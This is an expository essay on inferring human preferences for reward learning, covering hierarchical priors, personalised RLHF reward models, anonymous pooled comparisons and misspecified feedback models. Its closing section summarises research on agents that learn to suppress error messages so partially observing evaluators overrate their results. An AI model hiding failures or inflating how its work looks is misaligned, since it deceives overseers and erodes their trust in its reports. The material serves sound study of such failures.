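People routinely judge that someone acted against her own interests, and they often agree with each other. Theorem 1 applies to people as well, so Armstrong and Mindermann infer that they must share normative assumptions that they didn't learn from observation. A machine might use these assumptions too. If the tea drinker's friends all say that she orders tea from habit and would enjoy coffee more, that seems like evidence.

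But the friends' remarks are also behaviour, and a learner can't interpret them without a model of how people come to say such things. *Learning human preferences* (Armstrong, 2020) describes a good and a bad way this might turn out. In the good one, researchers label a few examples, such as "anchoring is a bias", and the learner generalises from them and can then use psychology papers and novels as information about what people want. In the bad one, preferences and biases are so entangled in the brain that a few labels can't separate them, and the learner's categories fail outside the labelled examples, however intelligent it is. Shared judgements also vary with culture and the order of the questions, so somebody has to decide whose judgements count.

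In a comment on Armstrong's post, Sammy Martin suggested comparing what people do with what they approve of. For example, someone may smoke every day but disapprove of smoking. If preferences affect actions and approval equally, any difference between the two must come from a bias. This comparison could reduce the number of labels needed, but it can't reveal a bias that affects both actions and approval, and the learner must still decide which of them is closer to what the person wants.

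The learner might also examine how a person reached a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who calls a bet at poker with a very strong hand. She may want Bob's money and judge from the cards that she will win, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and judge from his confidence that he has the better hand. She calls in both cases, but the two decision procedures use different information and compare it with her goal differently. Anyone who could read her procedure could tell the two cases apart, provided that the labels in it, such as "estimated chance of winning", mean what they appear to mean. For a human brain, someone would have to work out those labels first.

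In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) studied whether people can be led to answer the way a chosen feedback model assumes, rather than trying to infer how people form their answers. If this works, the learner's assumption becomes more accurate without any need to identify the planner. The approach applies only to feedback that researchers collect themselves, though, and closer agreement with the model doesn't by itself show that the answers reflect what people want.

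## Many people with different utilities

So far, the learner has studied one person at a time or assumed that several people share the same utilities, but in most groups people's utilities differ. A learner with answers from a thousand people could fit a separate utility function to each, but this ignores what they have in common. It could also fit one function to everybody, but that function may rank the options in the opposite order to people's average utility. A hierarchical prior is a compromise in which the learner estimates both each person's utilities and how utilities are distributed in the population. Other people's answers then improve the estimate for each individual, up to a limit.

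### Learning from other people's answers

Suppose that person *i* gives a weight of *w<sub>i</sub>* to having a balcony. In the simplest hierarchical model, weights vary between people, and each person's answers vary around her own weight:

*w<sub>i</sub>* ~ N(*m*, *v*)

*y<sub>ij</sub>* = *w<sub>i</sub>* + noise, where the noise ~ N(0, *q*)

N(*m*, *v*) is a normal distribution with mean *m* and variance *v*, and *y<sub>ij</sub>* is person *i*'s *j*th answer. Let *v* = 1 and *q* = 4. Each answer then adds 1/4 to the precision, about as much as a nearly even comparison did in the Bradley-Terry model.

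If she gives *n* = 10 answers, their average ȳ<sub>*i*</sub> has a variance of *q*/*n* = 0.4 around her true weight. A learner that uses only her answers, with a flat prior, therefore has a posterior variance of 0.4. A learner that also knows the population adds the two precisions:

1/*v* + *n*/*q* = 1 + 2.5 = 3.5

The posterior variance is 1/3.5, or 0.286. The posterior mean is

(*n*·ȳ<sub>*i*</sub> + (*q*/*v*)·*m*) / (*n* + *q*/*v*) = (10·ȳ<sub>*i*</sub> + 4·*m*) / 14

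Her own data count for 10/14 of the estimate, and the population counts as four extra answers that all equal *m*. If *m* is 0 and her answers average 1.4, the learner estimates her weight at 1.0. Statisticians call this pull towards the mean "shrinkage".

The learner also has to estimate *m*. People's averages scatter around *m* with variance *v* + *q*/*n* = 1.4, so with *N* people the estimate of *m* has variance 1.4/*N*. Because *m* has a weight of 4/14 in the estimate for each person, this uncertainty adds (4/14)² × 1.4/*N* to the posterior variance for that person.

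| People, with ten answers each | Variance of the population mean | Variance of one person's weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 0.400 |
| 10 | 0.14 | 0.297 |
| 100 | 0.014 | 0.287 |
| 1,000 | 0.0014 | 0.286 |
| unlimited | 0 | 0.286 |

The first ten people provide 90 per cent of the benefit. After that, only more answers from the person herself make much difference, and 100 of them would reduce her variance to 0.038. For someone who hasn't answered anything, the variance never falls below 1, however many other people answer.

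The learner can estimate *v* from how much people's averages vary if it knows *q*. If it doesn't, it needs at least two answers from each person. From single answers it can estimate only the total, *v* + *q* = 5, which could mean that people differ a lot or that they answer carelessly. A second answer from each person lets it distinguish these explanations, because the covariance between the first and second answers across people is *v*.

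### Who gains and who loses from pooling

The model assumes that people are exchangeable, meaning that swapping any two people's names would not change the learner's probabilities before it sees their answers. Bruno de Finetti proved that an unlimited exchangeable sequence behaves like independent draws from one unknown distribution, which justifies the first line of the model. The assumption fails if the learner knows something relevant about individuals, for example that Ann has three children and Ben lives alone. The learner can then let *m* depend on household size and assume exchangeability only among people in households of the same size.

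Pooling reduces the average error across the population but increases the expected error for people whose weights are far from the mean. If a person's weight is a distance δ from the population mean, the pooled estimate has an expected squared error of 0.204 + 0.082·δ², compared with 0.4 for an estimate from her answers alone. The pooled estimate therefore has a larger expected error for anyone more than 1.55 from the mean, or about 12 per cent of people in a normal population.

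Exchangeability also doesn't imply that the population is normal. Suppose that 90 per cent of people have weights around 0 and 10 per cent have weights around 3, with a variance of 0.19 within each group. The population mean is 0.3 and the variance is 1, so a learner that fits a single normal distribution uses nearly the same formula as before. After ten answers from someone whose weight is 3, it estimates 2.2 on average, and her expected squared error is twice what it would be without pooling. Data from more people in the same population would not correct this, but a model with two groups would.

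### Hyperpriors and sets of priors

For a single person, a hyperprior is equivalent to a single prior. If her weight is distributed as N(*m*, 1) and *m* as N(μ, 1), then the prior for her weight is N(μ, 2). With a credal set that contains N(*m*, 1) for every *m* from −2 to 2, the posterior means for her weight still span 4 × 4/14, or about 1.14, after ten answers.

With many people, the learner can find out *m*, so a set of hyperpriors can contract. Let the set contain N(μ, 1) for every μ from −2 to 2. The table shows how far apart the posterior means are across this set and the standard deviation of the person's weight under any one member.

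| People, with ten answers each | Range of means for *m* | Range of means for one person's weight | Standard deviation of her weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.33 | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| 10 | 0.49 | 0.14 | 0.54 |
| 100 | 0.055 | 0.016 | 0.54 |
| 1,000 | 0.006 | 0.002 | 0.53 |

The posteriors for her weight converge with one another, but none narrows much. The opposite happened with noisy records and near-ignorant priors, where each posterior narrowed but the range across the set did not.

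The set contracts because it was far from vacuous to begin with. If μ could be any real number, the set would be as inert as the same set of priors was for one person, so moving the ignorance up a level in the hierarchy doesn't remove the problem.

The learner also can't revise its beliefs about some features of a population, because nobody's feedback bears on them. Suppose half the people answer questions only about flats and the other half only about jobs. With enough people, the learner finds the mean and variance of both weights, but not the correlation between them. If Ann's weight for flats is one standard deviation above average, her expected weight for jobs could be anywhere from one standard deviation below average to one above. Adding people who answer on both topics would narrow that range, but adding any number who each answer on only one would not.

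### Personalised reward models

Researchers used hierarchical priors in inverse reinforcement learning before applying them to language models. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf (2011), in *Bayesian Multitask Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, placed a shared prior on the reward functions of several demonstrators or tasks and learned its parameters from all of them. Choi and Kim (2012), in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions*, sorted demonstrations into groups, each with its own reward function, without fixing the number of groups in advance. They used a Dirichlet process, a prior under which a new demonstration joins an existing group with probability proportional to the group's size and otherwise starts a new one. For example, if nine demonstrations form groups of six and three, the tenth might join the larger group with probability 0.6, join the smaller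 with probability 0.3, and start a new group with probability 0.1.

Recent methods use neural networks to do the same for people who compare a language model's replies. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method in which each person has a hidden vector *z* with a normal prior. One network, the encoder, turns a few of the person's answers into an approximate posterior for *z*. Another computes the reward of a reply given *z*. Training adjusts both networks to predict people's other answers, with a penalty for moving the posterior away from the prior. The prior on *z* is fixed, so the method, called variational preference learning, fits the population by changing how *z* affects the reward.

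Poddar and colleagues tested this on simulated users. In one dataset, two users agreed on the best and worst of four kinds of pet but disagreed about the middle two. In others, based on UltraFeedback, a public collection of rated replies, each user cared about one quality, such as helpfulness or honesty. The learner saw two to eight answers from each UltraFeedback user. The table shows the percentage of new comparisons that each reward model predicted correctly. The first four rows used GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and the last used the larger Llama 2 7B.

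| Dataset | One reward function for everyone | Variational preference learning |
|---|---|---|
| Pets, all pairs | 94.9 | 100 |
| Pets, only pairs on which users disagree | 63.3 | 100 |
| UltraFeedback, two users | 49.8 | 74.8 |
| UltraFeedback, four users | 53.5 | 61.5 |
| UltraFeedback, two users, larger model | 47.2 | 76.4 |

The figures for UltraFeedback overstate the likely gain in practice, because the researchers removed every pair on which all the users agreed. When two equally common types of user always disagree, no single reward function can predict their choices better than chance. The method still beat the single reward function when a quarter of a new user's answers were flipped at random. When half were flipped, which left no information about the user, the method and the single reward function did equally well.

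Why agreement matters so much is clear from a calculation by Kobalczyk, Fanconi and colleagues (2024), in *Few-shot Steerable Alignment*. Half the users always choose the more helpful reply and half the more honest one, and the two scores have a correlation of ρ across replies. A randomly chosen pair sets the two types against each other with probability

*c* = 1/2 − arcsin(ρ)/π

If the types disagree about the pair, the user's answer reveals her type. If they agree, the learner has to guess and is wrong half the time. The error rate after one answer is therefore (1 − *c*)/2, or 1/4 + arcsin(ρ)/2π. With a correlation of 0.7, only a quarter of pairs are informative and the error rate is 37 per cent. With a perfect correlation, the error rate stays at 50 per cent however many answers the user gives. For error-free users and independent pairs, the error rate after *k* answers is (1 − *c*)<sup>*k*</sup>/2,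 so ten answers bring it below 3 per cent when the correlation is 0.7.

Their own method is based on neural processes, networks that learn to make predictions from a small set of examples of any size. It converts each answer into a list of numbers, averages the lists and feeds the average to the reward model. In a synthetic test with two types of user, accuracy rose with the number of answers from the new user:

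| Answers from the new user | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 75.2% |
| 1 | 80.0% |
| 3 | 88.2% |
| 5 | 93.6% |
| 10 | 97.2% |

Without any answers from her, the method did about as well as a single reward function for everyone, which scored 75 per cent. Accuracy can approach 100 per cent here because there are only two types of people and neither makes errors. Real people probably don't fall into a few types, and if they don't, ten answers leave more uncertainty, as they did in the normal model.

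Reward factorisation makes the structure of the population explicit. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, write each person's reward as a weighted sum of *J* base reward functions that everyone shares:

*r<sub>i</sub>*(*x*, *y*) = λ<sub>*i*1</sub>·φ<sub>1</sub>(*x*, *y*) + … + λ<sub>*iJ*</sub>·φ<sub>*J*</sub>(*x*, *y*)

where *x* is a prompt, *y* a reply and λ<sub>*i*</sub> the list of person *i*'s weights. With *J* = 1, people differ only in the size and sign of a single weight, as the teachers with shared utilities and different reliabilities did. In one of the experiments, accuracy improved little beyond six base functions.

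The learner first estimates the base functions from many people's answers. The answers don't determine them uniquely, because replacing the base functions with mixtures of themselves and adjusting everyone's weights to match gives the same predictions. A single weight therefore has no fixed interpretation. For a new person, the base functions are already known, so estimating her weights is an ordinary logistic regression. The learner also keeps a confidence set, which contains her true weights with high probability if the base functions are right, and chooses the question whose predicted answer varies most across the weights in this set. Fifteen questions chosen this way worked as well as more than 40 random ones.

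Shenfeld and colleagues also tested the method on 28 volunteers, who each compared 30 pairs of replies. The learner estimated each volunteer's weights from the first 15 comparisons. In the other 15, the volunteers chose between a default reply from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, and a version adapted to their estimated preferences. They preferred the adapted version 67 per cent of the time (95 per cent confidence interval 57.4 to 76.6). This is better evidence than simulations can provide, especially since the base functions came from simulated users. However, the default reply was not adapted to the average volunteer, so some of the improvement may have come from changes that nearly everyone liked.

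In a simulated comparison, factorisation scored 77, 83 and 85 per cent after 5, 10 and 20 answers, while variational preference learning scored 78, 80 and 80. Its encoder seems to make little use of the later answers, although a posterior for an individual should keep narrowing as she gives more. A practical drawback of factorisation is that several people have to judge the same pairs before the learner can find the base functions. Most public datasets lack this overlap, so Shenfeld and colleagues had to generate the missing answers with language models.

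### What anonymous answers leave out

Developers often fit a single Bradley-Terry model to comparisons without recording who made them. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term hidden context for anything that affects the answers but that the learner can't see, such as who answered. They prove that the fitted model then ranks options by a voting rule called the Borda count, which scores each option by the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers it to a randomly chosen alternative. This ranking can differ from the ranking by average utility.

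Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, analyse a population with two types of people and two options. Suppose a change in how an assistant replies is worth 1 to 70 per cent of people and −4 to the other 30 per cent. The average is

0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.5

so keeping the old replies has the higher average utility. But people in the larger group pick the new replies 73.1 per cent of the time and those in the smaller group 1.8 per cent of the time. The share of answers in favour of the change is therefore

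0.7 × 0.731 + 0.3 × 0.018 = 0.517

The fitted model gives the new replies a utility of ln(0.517/0.483), or about 0.07, and ranks them first. If the loss to the smaller group were 100 instead of 4, the average utility would fall to −29.3, but the new replies would still be chosen 51.2 per cent of the time. Someone who already rejects an option nearly every time can't show a stronger dislike by rejecting it much more often.

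They also show how this distorts the weights in a model with several features. If the feature differences are normally distributed, the pooled fit is proportional to a weighted average of people's weights, and each person's influence is her average value of *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is her chance of picking the first option. The same factor measures how much an answer narrows a posterior. It is 0.20 when her utilities for the two options differ by 1 and 0.018 when they differ by 4, so people with strong preferences have less influence on the fit.

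With three options, a compromise that nobody values highly can win. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, give an example with three equally common types of reader:

| Length of summary | Type A | Type B | Type C | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| short | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1.33 |
| medium | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| long | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 |

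Medium has the lowest average utility, but it wins 50.3 per cent of its comparisons with each of the others. The fitted model therefore ranks it first, though only 0.013 above short and long. A more serious problem is that this model fits the frequencies perfectly. The anonymous answers contain no evidence of more than one type of reader, so a test of the model's fit would not detect the mistake.

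The pooled ranking also depends on which replies are in the dataset. In another of their examples, two replies are equally common and a third is rare. Raising the third reply's share from 2 to 4 per cent reverses the order of the other two, even with unlimited data and unchanged average utilities.

One could defend the Borda count by pointing out that it limits each person's influence on the outcome and doesn't require comparing the strength of different people's preferences. The average does require this comparison. It treats someone who rejects an option 98 per cent of the time as having more at stake than someone who rejects it 73 per cent of the time, but the first person may simply answer more carefully. Shirali and colleagues argue for the average because each person's answers determine their utilities only up to an added constant. Adding 10 to all of Ann's utilities wouldn't change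 any of her answers, but it could change the decision under a rule such as maximising the utility of the worst-off person. A weighted average avoids this. But their argument assumes that everyone's reliability is known and equal. If it isn't, each person's scale is undetermined too, and the average has a similar problem. The stronger objection to the Borda count seems to be that it depends on the dataset, since few people would choose a voting rule whose result can change when a rarely seen option appears slightly more often.

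### How many answers each person has to give

Shirali and colleagues prove that no algorithm can learn the ranking by average utility from anonymous comparisons. One of their proofs starts with any population, multiplies everyone's utilities by 100, and adds enough indifferent people to make the original group 1 per cent of the total. The average utilities stay the same, but at least 99 per cent of the answers are now coin tosses. With larger multipliers, the data approach pure coin tosses, whatever the population's ranking by average utility.

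The 51.7 per cent in the earlier example could come from the divided population, where the average is −0.5, or from one in which everybody slightly prefers the new replies, where the average is 0.07. If utilities have no upper or lower limit, the identified set for the average is the whole real line, no matter how many anonymous people respond.

One answer per person can be enough if people's utilities are distributed symmetrically around the average, as Aouad and colleagues assume. The normal model has this property. If the average difference in utility between two options is zero, every preference for the first is matched by an equally common and equally strong preference for the second, so each option gets half the answers. If the average favours the first option, that option gets more than half. The majority therefore agrees with the average on every pair. Their sign estimator picks the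 utility function that matches as many answers as possible, instead of the one that makes the answers most probable. It recovers the direction of the average weights with an error that shrinks as *n*<sup>−1/3</sup>, so halving the error takes eight times as many answers.

The estimator was tested on 200 simulated people, each based on a real person's answers to about 500 survey questions. For 43,834 pairs of replies, a language model estimated how likely each simulated person was to prefer one reply to the other. With 200,000 answers, the angle between the estimated and the true average weights was 41 degrees, compared with 63 degrees for the ordinary pooled fit. The estimate disagreed with the true average on about 8 per cent of pairs, down from 12 or 13 per cent. The estimator also did better than a method that tracked who gave each answer and sorted people into two, three or five groups.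 The simulated population wasn't exactly symmetric, so the estimator tolerates some asymmetry. It doesn't help with the 70–30 population, where the majority and the average disagree. Anonymous single answers also aren't enough to determine which kind of population they came from.

Two answers from each person reveal more. In the 70–30 population, if each person compares the two kinds of reply twice and answers independently each time, 37 per cent pick the new replies both times. If everyone had the same utilities, only 27 per cent would. Shirali and colleagues use such pairs of answers to estimate how much utilities vary between people, then correct the pooled fit:

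share choosing A ≈ σ(*D*) + ½·σ″(*D*)·*V*

Here *D* is the average difference in utility, *V* is its variance across people, and σ″ is the second derivative of the S-shaped function in the Bradley-Terry model. The two answers can be about different pairs of replies, because a model trained on many people's answers can fill in the missing combinations. The formula is an approximation for people who differ moderately. It fails in the 70–30 population, where the solution nearest the pooled fit rises from 0.07 to 0.12, further from the true −0.5.

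To learn the average exactly, they consider a panel with one member of every type, who all judge every pair. When the panel is unanimous, the odds that it chose A rather than B are the product of the members' individual odds. In the Bradley-Terry model, this product is

exp(*D*<sub>1</sub> + *D*<sub>2</sub> + … + *D<sub>k</sub>*)

where *D*<sub>1</sub> to *D<sub>k</sub>* are the members' utility differences. Unanimous verdicts therefore reveal the sum of the differences, and dividing by *k* gives the average. The cost is enormous. A panel of ten with the 70–30 split would be unanimous about once in 10,000 attempts. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types, any method that trains the language model directly on the panel's answers and reliably finds the best policy has to ignore every split verdict. This restriction doesn't apply to a learner that estimates a separate reward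 function for each type and then averages them. That learner can use all the answers, but it has to know which type gave each one, and to train and store a model for every type.

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2025) proposes learning a small collection of weighted reward functions that reproduces the disagreement in the population. If 30 per cent of people prefer reply A to reply B, functions with 30 per cent of the total weight should too. One anonymous answer per person is enough, provided that the learner can estimate the split on each pair of replies. But many collections can match the same splits. Suppose half of all people prefer long replies and half prefer formal ones. Two equally weighted functions, one favouring long, formal replies and the other short, informal ones, would match both splits, but so would a pair favouring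 long, informal replies and short, formal ones. The learner needs people who answer both questions to tell which pair describes the population.

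## When the feedback model is wrong

Statisticians call a feedback model misspecified when no candidate utility function gives the true probabilities of the feedback. The posterior usually still narrows to the candidates whose predictions come closest to the data, whether or not those candidates resemble the person's utilities. A feedback model can also predict every answer correctly and still be wrong about how the answers relate to what the person values. More feedback of the same kind can't reveal that mistake.

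### Settling on the closest predictions

The usual measure of closeness here is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. If answer *y* really occurs with probability *p*₀(*y*), and candidate *u* gives it probability *p<sub>u</sub>*(*y*), the divergence is

*D*(*u*) = Σ<sub>*y*</sub> *p*₀(*y*) · ln(*p*₀(*y*) / *p<sub>u</sub>*(*y*))

A candidate's divergence is zero if the candidate gives every answer its true probability, and positive otherwise. The difference between two candidates' divergences is the average shift per answer in the log-odds between them.

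Suppose a person picks A 80 per cent of the time, and the learner has only two candidates, which predict 70 and 95 per cent. Their divergences are 0.026 and 0.140. Both candidates are wrong, but if the learner starts at even odds and sees A picked 80 times in 100 choices, it favours the first by about 90,000 to one.

Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, proved that under certain conditions the posterior ends up confined to a set that depends on the model, the prior and the true distribution of the data. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*, showed that even in very flexible models the posterior concentrates around the candidates with the smallest divergence from the true distribution, and worked out how fast. Their theorem requires that the prior put enough probability near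 the closest candidate and that the model not be too complex. Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin (2013), in *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models*, give examples where the condition on the prior isn't enough by itself.

Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, proved that in smooth models with finitely many parameters, the posterior also approaches a normal distribution around the closest parameter value, and its width shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*. Brunel (2026), in *Bernstein-von Mises theorem for log-concave posteriors*, replaced the technical smoothness assumptions with the requirement that the logarithms of the likelihood and the prior both be concave in the parameters. A Bradley-Terry model with a weighted sum of features and a normal prior meets this requirement, so we should expect its posterior to narrow steadily even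 when people don't answer as the model assumes.

The posterior can also be too narrow or too wide. In an example from Kleijn and van der Vaart, the model assumes that measurements have a standard deviation of 1. If the true standard deviation is 3, a 95 per cent credible interval for the mean contains the true mean only about 49 per cent of the time. If it is 0.5, the interval almost always contains the true mean and is wider than necessary. *Bernstein - von Mises theorem and misspecified models* (Bochkina, 2022) reviews ways to correct the width. With these corrections, the interval contains the closest parameter value at the stated rate, but that value may still be far from the person's utilities.

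Berk showed that the posterior may not converge when several candidates are equally close to how the person actually answers. Suppose a learner allows only two weights for a balcony, 1 and −1, and the person doesn't care about balconies and answers by tossing a coin. If the options differ by one balcony, each pick of the flat with the balcony multiplies the odds in favour of 1 by *e*, or about 2.7, and each pick of the other flat divides them by *e*. After 100 answers, the person has typically picked one kind of flat about ten more times than the other, so the learner favours one weight by about 22,000 to one. As more answers arrive, the learner keeps swinging between near-certainty about one weight and near-certainty about the other.

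### An annotator who favours long replies

Suppose an annotator compares replies from a language model. She cares only about quality, but longer replies look more thorough to her, so she chooses as if her utility were

quality + 0.5 × length

with Bradley-Terry noise. The learner fits a Bradley-Terry model with a weight for quality and a weight for length, and treats both as her values. Her true weight on length is 0.

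The candidate with weights of 1 and 0.5 gives every answer its true probability, so its divergence is zero and the posterior concentrates on it. The table shows approximate results when the two replies in each pair differ by one unit of quality and one unit of length, with the longer reply better in half the pairs. The prior on each weight is normal with mean 0 and variance 1.

| Answers | Posterior mean of the length weight | Standard deviation | Standard deviations from the true value, 0 |
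|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.46 | 0.23 | 2 |
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.07 | 7 |
| 10,000 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 21 |

The fitted model predicts the annotator's choices perfectly. For example, when the better reply is also shorter, the annotator picks it 62 per cent of the time, and the model predicts 62 per cent. The learner's only error is to treat length as something the annotator values. If it is offered a reply that is one unit worse and three units longer, it scores the change at −1 + 1.5 = 0.5 and accepts it, although the annotator loses one unit of value.

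This model is misspecified in the sense used by researchers on inverse reinforcement learning, who apply the word to any difference between the assumed and the actual link from utilities to behaviour. It isn't misspecified by the statisticians' definition, though, since one of its candidates gives the true probabilities.

### Errors that show up in predictions

Careless answers are different. Suppose a person's true weight on some feature is 2, but she clicks at random on 10 per cent of questions, and the learner's Bradley-Terry model doesn't allow for this. Half the pairs differ by one unit of the feature and half by three. No single weight fits both kinds of pair, and the posterior settles at about 1.19:

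| Difference between the options | How often she picks the better one | Prediction with a weight of 1.19 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 77% |
| 3 | 95% | 97% |

With enough answers, the learner can see that its predictions are wrong. It can also detect the problem by changing the questions. The posterior would settle at 1.68 if every pair differed by one unit and at 0.97 if every pair differed by three. Under a correct model, the choice of questions affects how fast the posterior narrows but not where it settles, as long as the questions identify the weight. So if two learners asked different questions and became confident of different weights, they would have evidence that something was wrong.

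### Can a small error in the model ruin the inferred reward?

No feedback model is exactly right, so it matters a lot whether small errors in the model lead to small errors in the inferred utilities. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) give a pessimistic and an optimistic theorem, both for a learner that picks the reward parameters that make the demonstrations most probable.

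The pessimistic theorem applies to tasks with continuous actions, such as steering. For any assumed model and any set of demonstrations, a demonstrator can behave arbitrarily close to the model, in every state and under every reward, and still lead to a badly wrong inferred reward, with a squared error more than half the largest squared distance between any two parameter values. The proof changes the demonstrator's behaviour only in tiny intervals around the actions that appear in the data. In one illustration, the density of actions in such an interval is a billion times higher under some rewards than the model assumes. The interval can be narrow enough to keep the overall divergence small, even though the data fall exactly where the model is most wrong.

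Such a demonstrator would be a strange coincidence. The optimistic theorem excludes this case by requiring the log-probability of each action to be strongly concave in the reward parameters, with a minimum curvature *c*. Then

expected squared error ≤ (2/*c*) × average divergence between the demonstrator and the model

where the average covers the states that the demonstrator visits. Improving the model of the person therefore tightens the bound on the error.

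The theorem is about the reward and not just predictions, but two problems limit its use. First, it uses the divergence at the person's true reward, which the learner doesn't know. For the annotator, this divergence is about 0.024 per answer, but the learner can only estimate the divergence at the best-fitting weights, which is zero. Second, the concavity condition fails for comparisons of options with two or more features, because each comparison is informative in only one direction and the curvature in the others is zero.

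Hong and colleagues also bound the divergence for particular biases. If the person's discount factor differs from the assumed one, the bound is proportional to the difference, but it can be very loose. With five actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount factors of 0.8 and 0.9, the bound is 50.

Their experiments were more encouraging, because the error in the inferred reward grew gradually with the error in the feedback model. In three small grids, simulated demonstrators could settle for a nearby reward of 1 or head for a goal whose larger reward the learner had to infer. Some demonstrators underestimated the 30 per cent chance of slipping in a wrong direction, and others gave too little weight to future rewards. In a game about landing a spacecraft, the learner had to infer the landing pad's location from pilots who misjudged the engines or were still learning to fly.

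They also recorded ten people playing the landing game and trained a policy to imitate them. People tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The inferred location of the pad became more accurate as the learner's model was moved from near-optimal play towards the imitated human play. This is decent evidence that ordinary biases needn't be catastrophic, but the learner had to infer only one number in each task, and Hong and colleagues assumed that unlimited data would identify it. With more unknowns, an error in the model can distort the estimate in more ways.

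The simulations in *Human irrationality* are less reassuring. A learner that wrongly assumed noisy rationality did much worse than one that knew the person's bias, and this loss was far larger than the differences between biases. In one grid, a short-sighted person heads for a nearby reward because she doesn't look far enough ahead to notice a better one. A learner that assumes she considered both infers that the nearby reward is nearly as good.

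### Which errors inverse reinforcement learning tolerates

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give an exact condition for a wrong model to be harmless. Let *f* be the rule by which the learner thinks reward functions produce behaviour, and *g* the rule the person actually follows. With unlimited data, the learner finds a reward function that produces the observed behaviour under *f*. Suppose we decide in advance which reward functions count as equivalent, for instance those that rank all policies the same way, and suppose *f* never confuses reward functions that aren't equivalent. The learner is then certain to find a reward function equivalent to the true one if and only if

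*g*(*R*) = *f*(*t*(*R*)) for every reward function *R*

where *t* is some transformation that turns each reward function into an equivalent one. In other words, the person must always behave as the model would predict for a reward function equivalent to her own.

An incorrect but constant reliability parameter passes this test because it only rescales the rewards. The annotator fails it because she behaves as the model predicts for someone who values quality plus half a unit of length, and that person would rank replies differently.

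This condition distinguishes harmless errors from harmful ones but doesn't measure the harm. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, therefore define a distance between reward functions. The ordinary distance between lists of rewards is a poor choice. Doubling every reward can move a function a long way without changing what it recommends, while two functions with tiny rewards of opposite sign are close together and recommend opposite things. Their distance is calculated in three steps:

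1. Among all the versions of each reward function that differ only by potential shaping and redistribution, take the one with the smallest rewards.
2. Rescale it to length 1.
3. Take half the ordinary distance between the two results.

The result is 0 if the functions rank all policies the same way, and 1 if their rescaled versions are exact opposites. If we treat choosing a reply as a one-step task in which quality and length are uncorrelated and vary equally, the learned utilities are 0.23 from the annotator's true ones.

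Skalse and Abate conclude that "very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward function". A small error in the discount factor can have this effect. Suppose someone is indifferent between a reward of 1 now and another reward 50 steps later. If her discount factor is 0.95, the later reward must be 13 before discounting. A learner that assumes 0.99 infers 1.65, about an eighth of that, because the error of 0.04 compounds over 50 steps.

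Skalse and Abate also criticise Hong and colleagues for assuming a unique best-fitting reward function, for using the ordinary distance, and for relying on a concavity condition that is hard to interpret. These criticisms seem right about the theory, but they don't undermine the experiments. Skalse and Abate ask what is guaranteed for every reward function in a class, while Hong and colleagues tested a few natural biases in tasks with a single unknown. A learner could do well in those tasks and still have no guarantee in a richer one.

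### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies a common error, in which the learner assumes that the human evaluator saw everything the AI agent did. Evaluators often see only a log or a final answer. In the paper's model, the evaluator forms a belief about what happened and compares expected values under that belief, with Bradley-Terry noise.

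In one of their examples, an agent installs software and can suppress error messages. Suppose a visible failure is worth −5, a hidden failure −6 and not trying 0. When the log is empty, the evaluator thinks a hidden failure and no attempt are equally likely, so she values the outcome at −3. Hiding a failure therefore lowers the true value by 1 but raises her estimate by 2. She would rate an empty log below an error message only if she thought the probability of a hidden failure was above 5/6.

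If each course of events always produces the same log, the learner learns a function that scores events by how good they look to the evaluator. As in the annotator's case, this function predicts all her comparisons perfectly. Suppose a policy is optimal for this function but not for the true one. Lang and colleagues prove that it has at least one of two faults compared with a truly optimal policy that looks worse. In deceptive inflation, the policy looks better because it makes the evaluator overestimate its results more. In overjustification, it makes her underestimate its results less but lowers their true value, for example by printing long logs that she would rather not read.

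If the learner knew exactly what the evaluator believes after each log, it could correct for this, but perhaps not completely. Suppose an installation can succeed with or without error suppression, and the log looks the same. The evaluator gives suppression a probability of 0.2, and her comparisons show that this log is worth 5 to her on average. That fits a value of 5 for both kinds of success, but it also fits 0 for success without suppression and 25 for success with it:

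0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 25 = 5

An agent trained on the second set of values would suppress errors whenever it could.

Lang and colleagues call this remaining freedom the ambiguity. It contains every change to the values of whole courses of events that meets two conditions. For each possible log, the change must average to zero under the evaluator's belief about what happened, and some reward function over single states must be able to produce it. The second condition sometimes eliminates the ambiguity, because the same state can occur in many courses of events and must have the same reward in each.

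The tests used two small tasks and a simulated evaluator. In the second task, the default settings record only errors, so an empty log could mean either that the installation succeeded or that it was never attempted.

| Task and the evaluator's belief about an empty log | Learner that assumes she saw everything | Learner that knows her beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding errors is possible; 50% that a failure was hidden | hides errors | hides errors |
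| Hiding errors is possible; 90% that a failure was hidden | installs with normal logging | skips the installation (optimal) |
| Success is silent; 90% that it succeeded | skips the installation | installs with normal logging (optimal) |
| Success is silent; 10% that it succeeded | installs with long logs | installs with normal logging (optimal) |

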